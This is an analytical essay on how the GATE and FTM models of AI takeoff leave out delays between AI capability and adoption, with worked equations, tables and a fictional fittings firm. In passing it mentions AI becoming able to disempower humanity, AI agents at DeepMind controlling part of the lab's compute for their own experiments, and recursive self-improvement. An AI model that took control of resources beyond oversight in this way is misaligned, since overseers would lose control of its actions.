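If a GATE user thinks the model automates too fast, it is partly reasonable to raise the adjustment cost on chips until output grows at a believable pace. When economists estimate adjustment costs for ordinary machinery, they often mean to include installation and the production lost while workers learn to use the machine, as well as the supplier's premium for quick delivery. Slow adoption and scarce chips can also produce similar output figures for a few years, especially on hard tasks, where digital workers are scarce in GATE.

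The substitute barely works on easy tasks, though. GATE starts with such a surplus of digital workers on the tasks AI can already do that removing 99% of the chips that run AI would lower world output by only about 0.65%. If the chips stayed but firms used AI for only 1% of those tasks, output would fall by about 16%, which is more than any plausible chip shortage would cause.

A higher adjustment cost also slows training, because training and running AI draw on the same stock of chips. If the adjustment timescale doubled from 2 years to 4, spending the list price of the existing stock would add 26% to it instead of 37%. With 30% of chips failing each year, the stock would shrink by 4% rather than grow by 7%. AI would take longer to learn new tasks, but the planner would still use it for each task as soon as it had learned it. With slow adoption, by contrast, AI's abilities keep improving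 while its use falls further behind. A forecaster who treated slow adoption as a higher adjustment cost would therefore expect the most capable models years too late.

Software makes adjustment costs on chips an even weaker substitute, because better software immediately makes every existing chip more productive, while new hardware designs improve only new chips. Even if nobody bought another chip, effective compute in GATE would initially grow 40% a year, since software gains of 70% would exceed chip failures of 30%. No adjustment cost on chips, however high, can stop this growth. In a real firm, more efficient software might halve the cost of matching an invoice without speeding up the auditor's approval.

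The planner can always get chips faster by paying more, though the premium uses up output that people could have consumed. But paying an auditor ten times as much won't necessarily make the audit ten times faster, and the economy loses potential output during the wait. Slow chip production would also make chips expensive and keep almost all of them busy, whereas slow adoption by firms would leave developers with spare chips and a reason to cut their prices.

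### Published tests and Greenblatt's review

*GATE* suggests trying severe adjustment costs, or much milder ones to represent a manufacturing breakthrough, but gives no results for either case. The closest published simulations, by Potlogea and Ho, don't test adjustment costs either. Epoch AI warns that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice and that odd results may be errors, so the results of any such test are worth checking with slightly different settings.

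The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed GATE in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, which took him about three hours. He thought the model was better than earlier ones, including Davidson's, at showing how AI earns money that pays for more fabs. He also asked whether including inference compute changed the results. The arithmetic above suggests that it changes them very little for the easy tasks at the start of the simulation.

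His main doubt about chips was whether AI in GATE could change how fast people build fabs. Automated construction might speed up the work, and a far more capable AI might find a way to make chips without the existing supply chain. But GATE's formula keeps the timescale and exponent fixed throughout a simulation. AI makes the world richer, so the planner can spend more on chips, but doubling the stock in a year still costs ten times the list price, even after AI can do every task.

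If Greenblatt is right, GATE underestimates how fast chips would be built once AI becomes very capable. That error wouldn't cancel out GATE's omission of an adoption delay, because faster fab construction would add chips late in the transition, while slow adoption would reduce output from the first year.

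## Delays between capability and use

In both the FTM and GATE, AI starts work on a task as soon as it can do the task and there are enough chips to run it. A delay term is easy to add, and some newer models include one, though they differ in what it slows down.

### How the FTM and GATE leave the delay out

*GATE* restricts where the planner can run AI with a single rule:

$$C_{I,i}(t) = 0 \quad \text{for } i > f(t)$$

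Here $C_{I,i}$ is the compute that runs AI on task $i$, and $f$ is the automatable share. The planner can allocate any amount of compute to any task AI can do, including one it has only just become able to do, but none to other tasks. The paper presents the planner as a benchmark with minimal market frictions. Its discussion of limitations covers training data, retraining, competition among AI developers and laws that might protect some occupations, but not the time customers need to install AI.

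The FTM's definition of "readily" allows for up to a year of installation work, but the simulation omits this delay. If installing AI for invoice matching takes eleven months, the simulation treats the task as automatable at the start of those eleven months, and AI begins adding to output then.

### Davidson's account of the bias

Davidson warns that the FTM's output growth is too high, because AI produces nothing until firms install it. A delay would also slow AI progress, because AI in the FTM speeds up its own development. If the delay affected every use of AI, takeoff in his best-guess scenario would last between 5 years, as it would if AI were used immediately, and 12 years, as it would if AI were not used at all. Davidson expects only short delays in AI research and chipmaking, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers. If he is right, delays would mostly affect the rest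 of the economy, and would slow AI progress mainly by limiting the growth of training budgets.

If delays shrink as AI improves, firms can end up automating several tasks at about the same time. Davidson's one-year rule limits only the necessary delay, which is how long installation takes when an organisation makes it a priority. The actual delay can be much longer. Suppose a fittings firm could install an invoice system in three months but puts it off for three years because the finance director is busy with a new factory. A later AI that connects itself to the accounting software might remove the reason for waiting. The firm would then automate invoices, purchasing and payroll in the same year, even though AI had learned to do them at different times.

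Whether delays make takeoff slower or faster overall depends on how it is measured, according to a footnote in the copy of the study published by Open Philanthropy. If the start and end are both defined by what AI could do, delays slow takeoff because AI contributes less to its own development. If both are defined by actual impact, such as annual growth rising from 5% to 20%, takeoff may be faster overall because the delays shrink.

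Davidson worries most about the mixed case, where the interval starts when AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to output and ends when AI becomes capable of killing everyone. A delay in deployment postpones only the start. If AI could add the $10 trillion in 2030 but firms took three years to install it, the economic impact would arrive in 2033. If AI became capable of killing everyone in 2032, that warning would come a year too late. Davidson expects this interval to be many years shorter than the FTM predicts, and thinks it could well be negative.

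After the simulations had run, he used his judgement to correct for the missing delay. He generally lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30% to allow for slow deployment of AI in AI research, slow reallocation of workers, and work that the model omits, such as gathering training data. He also raised the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year by about ten percentage points, mostly because AI's abilities might jump suddenly.

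| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100% in the simulations | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The two adjustments almost cancel out at the median, which rises only from 2.9 years to 3. The longer takeoff shows up at the higher percentiles, where the estimate rises by about a third at the 80th and by 60% at the 90th. The 30% covers retraining and data as well as the deployment delay, so it doesn't measure that delay alone. It lengthens the time between two levels of capability but doesn't change the FTM's output figures.

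### Adding a delay to the equations

Let $f$ be the automatable share and $a$ the adopted share. The simplest delay has organisations close a fixed fraction of the gap between them each year:

$$\dot a = \theta\,(f-a)$$

where $\theta$ is the speed of adoption and the dot means change per year. In GATE, a modeller could put $a$ in place of $f$ in the rule above and in the equation for the amount of each task. Training would still determine $f$, so AI could go on improving while its use lagged behind.

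The numbers in the following example are invented, and no published model uses them. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and organisations already use it for all of them. The automatable share then rises by 10 percentage points a year. With $\theta$ at 0.2, a fifth of the gap closes each year, counted continuously. The adopted share after $t$ years is

$$a(t) = f(t) - \frac{0.1}{\theta}\left(1-e^{-\theta t}\right)$$

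After five years AI could do 60% of tasks, but organisations use it for only 28%, a gap of $0.5 \times (1-e^{-1})$, or about 32 percentage points. With $\rho$ at −0.5 and displaced workers free to move to other tasks, labour input can rise to at most 2.7 times its level without AI. If organisations used AI for everything it could do, the limit would be 15.6 times. With today's buildings and machines and GATE's exponent of 0.65, output could rise at most 1.9-fold in the first case and 6-fold in the second.

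At this speed, a newly automatable task waits five years on average before an organisation hands it to AI, and half of such tasks are still waiting after three and a half years. Other speeds give these results after five years, when AI could do 60% of tasks:

| Adoption speed ($\theta$) | Average wait | Adopted share | Ceiling on labour input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 21% | 2-fold |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 28% | 2.7-fold |
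| 0.5 | 2 years | 42% | 5-fold |
| 1 | 1 year | 50% | 8-fold |
| 2 | 6 months | 55% | 11-fold |
| no delay | none | 60% | 15.6-fold |

None of these speeds is an estimate, but the table shows that short delays matter more than one might expect. Halving the wait from ten years to five raises the ceiling from 2-fold to 2.7-fold, while removing a six-month wait raises it from 11-fold to 15.6-fold. A few percentage points of adoption raise the ceiling more when adoption is already high, because few tasks are then left to people. Even a modeller who expects firms to adopt quickly can't safely ignore the delay when forecasting output for a particular year.

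The delay also changes the growth rate. In year five of the example, the ceiling on output is rising at about 17% a year, compared with 49% without the delay (both figures compound continuously). AI can do every task after nine years, but organisations use it for only 58% of them by then and don't reach 95% until year twenty. During those later years, the share left to people shrinks by a fifth a year and the output ceiling rises by about 39% a year. A fixed adoption speed therefore limits growth, but to a rate far above any in economic history.

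That late growth depends on the generous assumptions that every adopted task gets unlimited AI and that the last organisations are as willing to adopt it as the first. If some never adopt AI, because a law prevents it or their customers object, the adopted share stays below 100% and the boom ends early.

The same equation can represent Davidson's shrinking delays. Suppose $\theta$ jumps from 0.2 to 1 after year five, perhaps because AI has learned to do most of the installation work. Over the next two years, the automatable share rises from 60% to 80%, while the adopted share rises from 28% to 67%. The ceiling based on what AI could do grows eightfold, while the ceiling based on what organisations use it for grows tenfold, from 2.7 to 28. If $\theta$ had stayed at 0.2, the ceiling based on use would have reached only 5.2. AI's economic impact would grow faster than AI itself improved, because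 organisations would be working through a backlog of unused capabilities.

The adopted share has to count each firm's tasks separately. Suppose one firm in ten uses AI to match invoices and chips are plentiful. GATE adds up all the digital workers on invoice matching across the whole economy, so those few firms would be enough to make the task count as unlimited. But their spare capacity doesn't help the other nine in ten, whose clerks still match invoices by hand. If a modeller applied the delay to the number of digital workers on each task, instead of the share of tasks that organisations have handed over, slow adoption would seem to have almost no effect.

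A delay would also change what GATE's planner buys. If the planner bought a chip for each new task as soon as AI could do it, and organisations took five years on average to adopt, the chips would lose about 60% of their capacity before they were used, because GATE assumes they wear out at 30% a year. A planner who knew about the delay would buy those chips later, and would value training less because its benefits would be further off. The example holds AI progress at 10 percentage points a year, so it leaves out any slowdown in progress caused by the lower investment.

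### A fixed adoption curve

In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, a March 2026 stress test of rapid AI adoption, the diffusion fraction (the part of the automatable share that firms actually automate) is

$$d(t) = \frac{\bar d}{1+e^{-\kappa(t-t_0)}}$$

The ceiling $\bar d$ is 0.8, so firms never automate more than 80% of the tasks AI can do. The paper puts the long-run automatable share at 40% to 80% of tasks. At the midpoint of that range, firms end up automating 48% of all tasks.

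The adoption speed $\kappa$ is 2, which takes adoption from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about 2.2 years. That is fast for a parameter meant to represent the slowness of large organisations, though it suits a stress test. The paper gives no value for $t_0$, the date when adoption reaches half its ceiling, which matters at least as much as the speed. If that date is one year away, firms already use AI for 9.5% of the tasks it can do. If it is five years away, they will use AI for less than 2% of those tasks for the next three years.

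The curve depends only on the date, so it treats a task that AI mastered years ago the same as one it has just mastered. Three years after the midpoint, the fraction is almost at its ceiling. If AI then became able to do another 10% of tasks, firms would immediately automate another 8% of all tasks. The delay applies to AI as a single technology that firms learn to use once, whereas in the equation with $\theta$ each new task has its own delay. A single delay is reasonable if the fittings firm's invoice system can take on payroll with a simple update, but much less reasonable if payroll needs its own testing and audit.

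In the stress test, the fraction of adoption, $d(t)$, scales how fast AI reduces labour's share of income. The paper argues that falling demand pushes firms to adopt AI sooner, but it represents that pressure with a separate term for the labour share, while adoption still follows a fixed schedule. A recession in the model can therefore cut labour income further without raising $d(t)$.

In the model, AI capability grows by 5%, 20% or 40% a year, depending on the scenario, and the cost of using AI falls by 30% a year. Compute is not an input and appears only in the policy proposals, which include a tax on running AI and controls on large training runs. The model can show what happens when firms adopt AI quickly or slowly, but not whether there are enough chips to support that adoption, or whether slower adoption would leave less money for training.

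### Adoption as a choice about cost

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, let firms decide when to use AI. A firm compares the wage for an hour's task with the full cost of getting an acceptable result from AI:

$$\text{cost} = \min\left\{\,w,\;\; \frac{p_X k}{\gamma} + w v\,\right\}$$

Here $w$ is the hourly wage, $p_X$ the price of compute, $k$ the compute the task needs (including failed attempts), $\gamma$ the efficiency of AI, and $v$ the hours people spend reviewing and correcting the result. The firm uses AI whenever the second amount is smaller.

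The clerk in the earlier example needs six minutes to match an invoice and two to check an AI's match. At $30 an hour, matching by hand costs $3 and checking costs $1, so AI is worthwhile if the compute costs less than $2 per invoice, and it costs a fraction of a cent.

Firms compete for compute in this model, so when more of them use AI, the price of compute rises and some tasks go back to people. The model includes compute for running AI but not for training it, and Esposito and Zhang choose how much $\gamma$ improves.

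In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm switches to AI as soon as the cost comparison favors it. They note that if integration had an upfront cost, the later savings would also have to cover it, but their main version assumes that established firms already have what they need. The delays come from other parts of the model.

One of them concerns sales. A firm that has cut its costs may need years to find more customers, so existing products expand according to

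$$\dot q = \lambda\,(q^* - q)$$

where $q$ is the amount a firm sells of a product and $q^*$ is the amount it would sell if it could expand freely. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, half the gap closes in about three and a half years. The equation has the same form as the adoption equation above and even the same speed, but it describes what happens after a firm has installed AI. The fittings firm might automate its invoices in March and sell no more fittings until the following year. In the meantime it needs fewer hours of work.

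The other delay spreads a 50% gain in AI efficiency over about seven years. Half of the gain arrives within 3.6 years and 95% within 7.1. In every case, starting a new business project also becomes easier at once. The effect on the hours that firms pay for is as follows:

| Case | Largest fall in hours | Back to normal after | Hours after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden gain, firms expand freely | 0.07% | 4.1 years | +0.27% |
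| Sudden gain, firms expand slowly | 4.58% | 3 years | +0.32% |
| Gain over seven years, firms expand slowly | 0.23% | 6.8 years | +0.32% |

Spreading the gain over seven years makes the largest fall in hours about twenty times smaller, but the result after 15 years is the same. A gain spread over two years reduces hours by 1.1% to 1.9% at the lowest point if firms expand at this speed or more slowly. In this model, the pace of AI's arrival mostly determines how disruptive the transition is and has little effect on where the economy ends up. That conclusion holds for a single 50% gain in efficiency, but in GATE, AI keeps improving and its output funds further improvement, so an early delay could still have effects 15 years later.

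Esposito and Zhang chose seven years to match the observed spread of AI at work. But in their equations, AI itself improves slowly, and each firm uses it as soon as it becomes cheaper than a person. This makes little difference when the only question is how many hours people work. In a compute-based model, it would make AI improve too slowly, which is also the flaw in using adjustment costs to imitate slow adoption.

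Some models use "friction" to mean other kinds of obstacles. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) simulates an economy in which firms can become locked into older technology, and in which producing and checking new knowledge takes effort. Growth comes from accumulating knowledge rather than from larger training runs. Lock-in could be one reason the fittings firm keeps its old accounting software, but the effort of checking knowledge slows the discovery of new methods as well as their use. Tritsaris finds that wages rise with the stock of knowledge, while labour's share of income depends mainly on capital per worker, so the two can move largely independently. A policy that speeds up research could therefore raise wages without giving workers a larger share of output.

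### Delays at the developer

A customer can't begin installing an AI model until its developer releases it. If the developer holds each model for $h$ years after training, the adoption equation becomes

$$\dot a(t) = \theta\,\big[f(t-h) - a(t)\big]$$

In the invented example, a six-month hold reduces the adopted share after five years from 28% to 25%, and the ceiling on labour input from 2.7-fold to 2.4-fold. If customers adopted AI as soon as it was available, the same hold would reduce the ceiling from 15.6-fold to 11-fold. A developer's hold therefore lowers the ceiling most when customers adopt quickly. The reduction may be smaller than the equation implies if customers use the time to connect an older model, because a firm that has already done the integration can often switch to a new model in days.

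The stress test uses one parameter, $\kappa$, to represent both firms' integration work and delays before release, listing pre-release safety evaluations among the policies that would lower it. But during a release delay, the developer can use the model internally while customers wait, whereas a customer's delay in installing a released model doesn't restrict who may use it. AI progress can therefore continue at full speed during a release delay while output gains nothing.

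Recent decisions at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, affect three different points in this sequence. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026):

- Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In the equation, this delays $f$, what AI is able to do.
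- It paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This increases $h$ for customers.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This delays the feedback from AI to its own development.

Under the procedures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model similarly needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. A slow first review would delay research at OpenAI and everything that follows, while a slow second review would delay only customers' access.

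The FTM and GATE have none of these stages. GATE's planner controls both training and use, so it has no reason to train a model and then withhold it. *GATE* acknowledges that the planner rules out strategic decisions by developers about when to release their models. Davidson's 30% correction allows for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for unusual efforts to slow down out of caution, such as delaying deployment by more than six months. If Anthropic's pause on general release lasted that long, even his adjusted estimates would not account for it.

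The model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on AI software research inside a leading developer. It leaves out automation in the wider economy, so it doesn't include delays from customers who are slow to adopt AI. Within the developer, AI can take over more of the coding as effective compute increases. The model therefore doesn't directly represent a pause in releases, but a delay before internal use would slow the process it describes.

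*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) reports forecasters' estimates that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is far less than six weeks, which is plausible when only one company pauses, and it continues its smaller-scale research while its competitors carry on. The estimate covers only the delay to training, not the pause's effect on general release, which could delay customers' use by months without changing the date of any capability.

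The 14-day wait should also have a small effect at first. If a new model made Anthropic's researchers 10% more productive than the previous one did, two weeks without it would set them back by a little over a day. The delay matters more as progress speeds up. One year before full automation, the FTM's median doubling time for software efficiency is 0.2 years, so software would improve by about 14% during the wait. Davidson thinks the first doubling after AI can do every cognitive task might take a month or less, in which case two weeks would be about half a doubling.

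Developers also face delays before a model exists. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* measures the time from planning a new model to deploying it, and argues that it is growing because developers now have to buy tens of thousands of chips, where they once rented a few. Much of this lead time should be counted as part of the cost of building quickly. But investors also add delay because they prefer to increase spending in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and look at the returns from each step before paying for the next.

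Developers' delays add to those of their customers if investors wait for sales before funding a larger model. If a tenfold larger model takes a year to build and customers take another two years to use it profitably, cautious investors may wait three years before paying for the next increase in size. GATE's planner never waits for sales, but in an economy with such investors, slow adoption would hold back the training of later models as well as the use of existing ones.

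## The case for leaving adoption delays out

A defender of the FTM and GATE can accept that organisations take years to adopt AI and still give four arguments for leaving the delay out of the model. First, AI speeds up its own development mainly through work in AI laboratories and chip companies, which adopt it quickly. Second, very capable AI will need little installation. Third, large profits will push firms to adopt it quickly. Fourth, GATE's output figures describe what an economy could produce and were never meant as forecasts.

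In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's study rated the missing adoption delay a medium-severity problem, less serious than the weak evidence for the FLOP gap.

### AI research and chip production

In the FTM, progress in AI's capabilities depends far more on laboratories using AI to improve AI than on accounts departments using it to match invoices. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that automation becomes a significant source of better software and chips, compared with growing human investment, once AI has taken over about 25% of cognitive tasks. Automation also raises spending on chips by making the world richer, but that effect becomes significant only at about 45%. Bottlenecks would push both figures up somewhat. On these estimates, slow adoption in the wider economy barely delays progress in AI's capabilities before AI can do nearly half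 of all cognitive work.

Davidson's forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives reasons to expect quick adoption in AI laboratories besides light regulation and the absence of wary customers. Programming has plenty of training data, AI research rarely involves physical work, and researchers already understand the tasks they would be automating. Davidson expects that by the time AI could automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, it will have automated at least 20% of those in AI research, and perhaps 40%. That would make the research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

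Laboratories also avoid much of the delay in moving workers to new tasks. Asked by a reader about unemployment, Davidson replied that AI might automate all of trucking, but that he didn't expect it to take over any complete job in AI research. A truck driver would have to find other work, while a researcher who no longer writes code can start planning experiments the same afternoon. The argument weakens if AI does take over whole research jobs. Davidson accepts that fewer people would then be improving AI than the FTM assumes, and that human-level AI would arrive later.

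Google's programmers have adopted AI about as fast as this argument requires. AI wrote 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review this code. Engineers working with AI agents finished one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier.

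AI progress as a whole did not speed up to match. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and DeepMind's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

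A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the process runs on its own. According to Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026), AI agents control part of the laboratory's computing budget and use it for their own experiments, but the laboratory hasn't disclosed how large that part is.

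The October and November statements can both be true. Improvements get harder to find as a field advances, so in the FTM, research effort has to keep growing just to hold progress steady. If AI supplied the extra effort in 2026, it could have been a major factor in progress even though progress didn't accelerate. Frequent releases don't show whether progress accelerated, because a developer can release four variants of one generation without improving its models any faster.

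A small acceleration would also be hard to detect. Suppose writing code used to take up a fifth of research work, and AI now saves half of that time. Researchers can then do about 11% more work, but progress speeds up by less than that because they still have to wait for computing power to run experiments. The evidence from Google therefore supports the claim that laboratories adopt AI quickly, but it doesn't yet show the large effect on progress that the FTM's forecast depends on. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement whose signatories include senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress.

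Even a short delay would matter more once AI did all the research. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a "software-only singularity", in which better software lets AI do more research on the same chips, and that research improves the software further. If each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. Davidson puts the probability of this at about 65%, and expects the acceleration to last until software is 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. The reviewer objected that growth can accelerate without limit only if the time between finding an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero.

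For example, suppose the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take about four and a half months. If the laboratory needs two extra weeks to test and install each improvement before building on it, the ten doublings take about nine months, and software can never double more than once every two weeks. The reviewer is right that a minimum delay rules out a true singularity. But the thousandfold improvement still takes less than a year, so a forecaster who only wants to know roughly when it happens could ignore a delay this short.

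The reviewer also doubted that Davidson could account for delays by narrowing the FLOP gap. Delays and a narrower gap might shorten takeoff by the same amount, but growth during takeoff could follow a completely different path in each case.

The argument fits chip production less well than software. Chip companies may not have to persuade wary customers before using AI to design a chip, but they still have to manufacture it, and Davidson's post says production might grow slowly partly because the supply chain is immensely complex. He also accepts that deployment could take so long that human-level AI arrives before earlier AI has had much effect on hardware. In that case, the FTM would overstate how much AI speeds up its own development, even if every software laboratory adopted AI immediately.

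### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that better AI would be much easier to adopt. He expected it to become a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company could take on much like a new employee. It would read the company's documents, use the same software as everyone else, message colleagues and work alone on a project for weeks. A company has to change its procedures to use a weaker AI, and drop-in workers may arrive before it has finished. Aschenbrenner thought AI's economic value might therefore rise quite suddenly.

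At the fittings firm, such an AI could use the accounting program on a screen as the clerks do, so the firm wouldn't need a contractor to connect it to the program. It might learn within a day which supplier bills twice. But the finance director would still have to decide how much the AI may pay out without asking, and the auditor might still want someone else to approve large payments. The firm could already have sent its invoices to remote workers in a country with lower wages, but it has kept its four clerks. A drop-in AI would have to be much cheaper or better than those remote workers to change the director's mind, though it may well be both.

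In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can spread only as fast as people and organisations change. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, and expect each to move at its own pace. One precedent they cite is electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they changed how their factories were laid out and how people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

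The comparison with electricity is weaker for a drop-in worker than for ordinary software, because a capable AI might be able to plan the new factory, which an electric motor couldn't do. But the owners would still have to pay for the rebuilding and close the old production line during the work, and those steps may have been harder than the planning when factories switched to electricity.

New firms could avoid the problem by organising their work around AI from the start. Suppose such firms have 1% of the market for kitchen fittings and double their share every year, which is very fast for manufacturers that have to buy presses and find customers. They would still take more than five and a half years to reach half the market, almost twice as long as the FTM's median takeoff.

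The US National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) says that time lags and the need for complementary investments slowed the productivity gains from earlier technologies, and may do the same for AI. But it also says that AI has potential uses in more sectors and could affect a very large share of tasks. That breadth could increase the total gain without making installation faster at any single firm.

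In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil finds the same disagreement in forecasts about jobs. One camp expects continued jumps in what AI can do and fairly seamless adoption. The other expects technical limits to hold AI back, and errors and the work of managing change to slow companies down. AI might also improve as fast as the first camp expects while companies change as slowly as the second expects, and a model without an adoption delay is most wrong in that case.

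In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", a far more capable and general kind of AI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it soon. On that view, a modeller needs an adoption delay for most of the transition but might drop it near the end, whereas the FTM and GATE leave it out throughout.

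Davidson expects AI to be deployed more slowly than its capabilities grow. In his post, capabilities takeoff lasts about three years, but he expects deployment to take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of tasks, if developers succeed in making AI that does what people intend. Besides the usual delays with new technology, he expects threatened workers and organisations to resist, and people to be cautious about letting AI make decisions. He isn't confident in the ten-year estimate, partly because superhuman AI might persuade regulators to let firms use it.

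### Profits and the single firm

Large profits are a reason to expect short delays even if AI remains awkward to install. At Davidson's 20% milestone, AI could add $10 trillion a year, more than eighty times the roughly $120 billion a year he thought the world was spending on research into chips and AI software. That gap should attract investors to AI, but it doesn't show how soon a particular customer will install it.

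If AI matches the invoices and clerks check each result, the fittings firm saves about 333 hours a month, or $10,000 at $30 an hour. A $20,000 installation pays for itself in two months. But if the firm has sales of $40 million a year, the yearly saving of $120,000 is only 0.3% of sales, and a new factory may deserve more of the finance director's attention. The $10 trillion is spread across a great many decisions like this one, and each firm has to weigh them against whatever else it is doing.

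Rapid AI progress can also make it profitable to wait. Suppose the project, including cleaning up the supplier records and satisfying the auditor, costs $200,000 this year, and next year's AI will cut that to $50,000. By waiting, the firm gives up $120,000 in savings but spends $150,000 less on the project, so it gains $30,000 overall. A year later it has no reason to wait again, because even if the project became free, the firm would save only $50,000 by giving up another $120,000. Each delay is short, but delays can recur with every task for which the firm expects much better AI soon.

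Competition can make firms adopt AI sooner. If rival manufacturers use AI to cut their overheads and lower their prices, the fittings firm will lose customers until it does the same. But once all of them have installed AI, much of the gain may go to the builders who buy the fittings. The firm may therefore be motivated more by fear of falling behind than by hope of lasting profit, and that fear begins only after some rivals have adopted AI.

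According to the consultancy McKinsey, rapid adoption can also slow or reverse if a product causes unintended harm or doesn't raise productivity soon enough. If the AI pays a forged invoice in its first month, the fittings firm might return to manual matching for years, even if the AI would have been profitable on average.

The developer's share of the profit also matters. Running AI on a year's invoices costs the fittings firm perhaps several hundred dollars and saves it $120,000. If developers compete until prices fall close to that cost, almost all the gain goes to the firm and its customers. This helps adoption but leaves developers with little money for larger training runs. In the same exchange with a reader, Davidson called the lack of profit incentives a significant weakness of the FTM. He said AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to pay for training runs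 much above, say, $5 billion.

A developer may also prefer not to sell its best models. Davidson suggests in his post that a laboratory able to automate AI research might use them to improve the next generation instead of deploying them in the wider economy. The incentive to do this grows as future AI looks more profitable. He thinks laboratories would still sell some services to raise money, and that other companies might specialise in serving customers the leading laboratories ignored.

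The FTM and GATE can't show whether profits shorten adoption delays, because neither model includes firms that decide when to install AI. A useful test would need a model in which firms choose when to install AI and pay for the installation, and developers set prices.

### GATE as a benchmark

Epoch AI defends GATE more modestly, explaining in the paper that it used a social planner to avoid potentially arbitrary assumptions about the markets for AI, which it leaves to later work. A model with a planner can still show what chips, software and labour would make possible if nobody were slow to use them.

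Epoch AI's advice against treating the results as precise predictions is consistent with this limit, but some of the uses it proposes are not. The GATE paper suggests that users can calibrate their expectations about investment, growth and the timing of automation. It also presents the model as a more comprehensive assessment of AI's "likely economic impact" than research within a single discipline. Predicting the year in which growth will reach 10% requires accounting for adoption delays.

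Leaving out adoption delays also creates a problem for studying labour market regulation, taxes and subsidies, which Epoch AI mentions as areas where researchers could adapt the model. A subsidy for installing AI sooner would have no effect on adoption in GATE, because adoption there is already immediate. If a government made every firm wait a year for an audit, GATE would count the whole year as lost output. Many real firms would have taken longer than a year to adopt AI anyway, so the rule would reduce output by less than GATE implied.

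Potlogea and Ho found that obstacles slowed growth in GATE less than they had expected, but they did not test slow installation. Slow installation can limit output even when workers move freely and investors know exactly what AI will be able to do.

GATE isn't a strict upper limit on growth either. It leaves out technological progress outside AI, so a real economy could in principle grow faster than the modeled one for some years despite slow adoption. Adding an adoption delay to GATE would reduce the welfare its planner can achieve, but modelers would still need to estimate the effects of everything else it omits separately.

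A delay also changes how much to invest in AI, which is a question well suited to a planner. Suppose the average wait in the earlier adoption equation is five years, and each automated task yields a constant annual gain once organisations adopt AI for it. A planner who discounts the future at 5% a year would value a newly automatable task 20% less than if adoption were immediate. At 10%, the planner would value it a third less. The planner would still invest, but less than in GATE.

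### Capability dates and the money for chips

Slow adoption undermines the FTM's forecast of output more than its forecast of when AI reaches a given capability. If laboratories adopt AI quickly and investors keep paying for chips, AI can keep improving while the fittings firm still matches its invoices by hand. Output will then rise later than the model predicts, and knowing when AI reaches a given capability is not enough to work out how much later.

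Wages also depend on what firms have installed, so training an AI that can match invoices doesn't immediately make clerks redundant. Clerks' pay might even rise for a while if young people avoid the occupation before firms stop needing it. A wage forecast therefore has to include both adoption and people's expectations about it.

Anyone who relies on economic statistics to warn of dangerous AI faces a similar problem. Davidson estimates a roughly 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to output, excluding its work in AI research, when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. Automating about 6% of cognitive tasks would add that much, but he expects AI by then to be able to do more than 60% of them, and probably more than 85%. Slow deployment could explain much of the difference. Davidson stresses that the 15% is one of his least reliable estimates.

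The forecasts of capability and output are connected because somebody has to pay for the next generation of chips. In the FTM, spending on chips rises with economic growth but otherwise follows a set schedule, whether or not customers have bought anything. The study mentions revenue from AI products and impressive demonstrations as possible sources of the money, but models neither in detail. The capability forecast is therefore robust to slow sales partly because Davidson assumed that investors would keep funding chips while they waited for returns.

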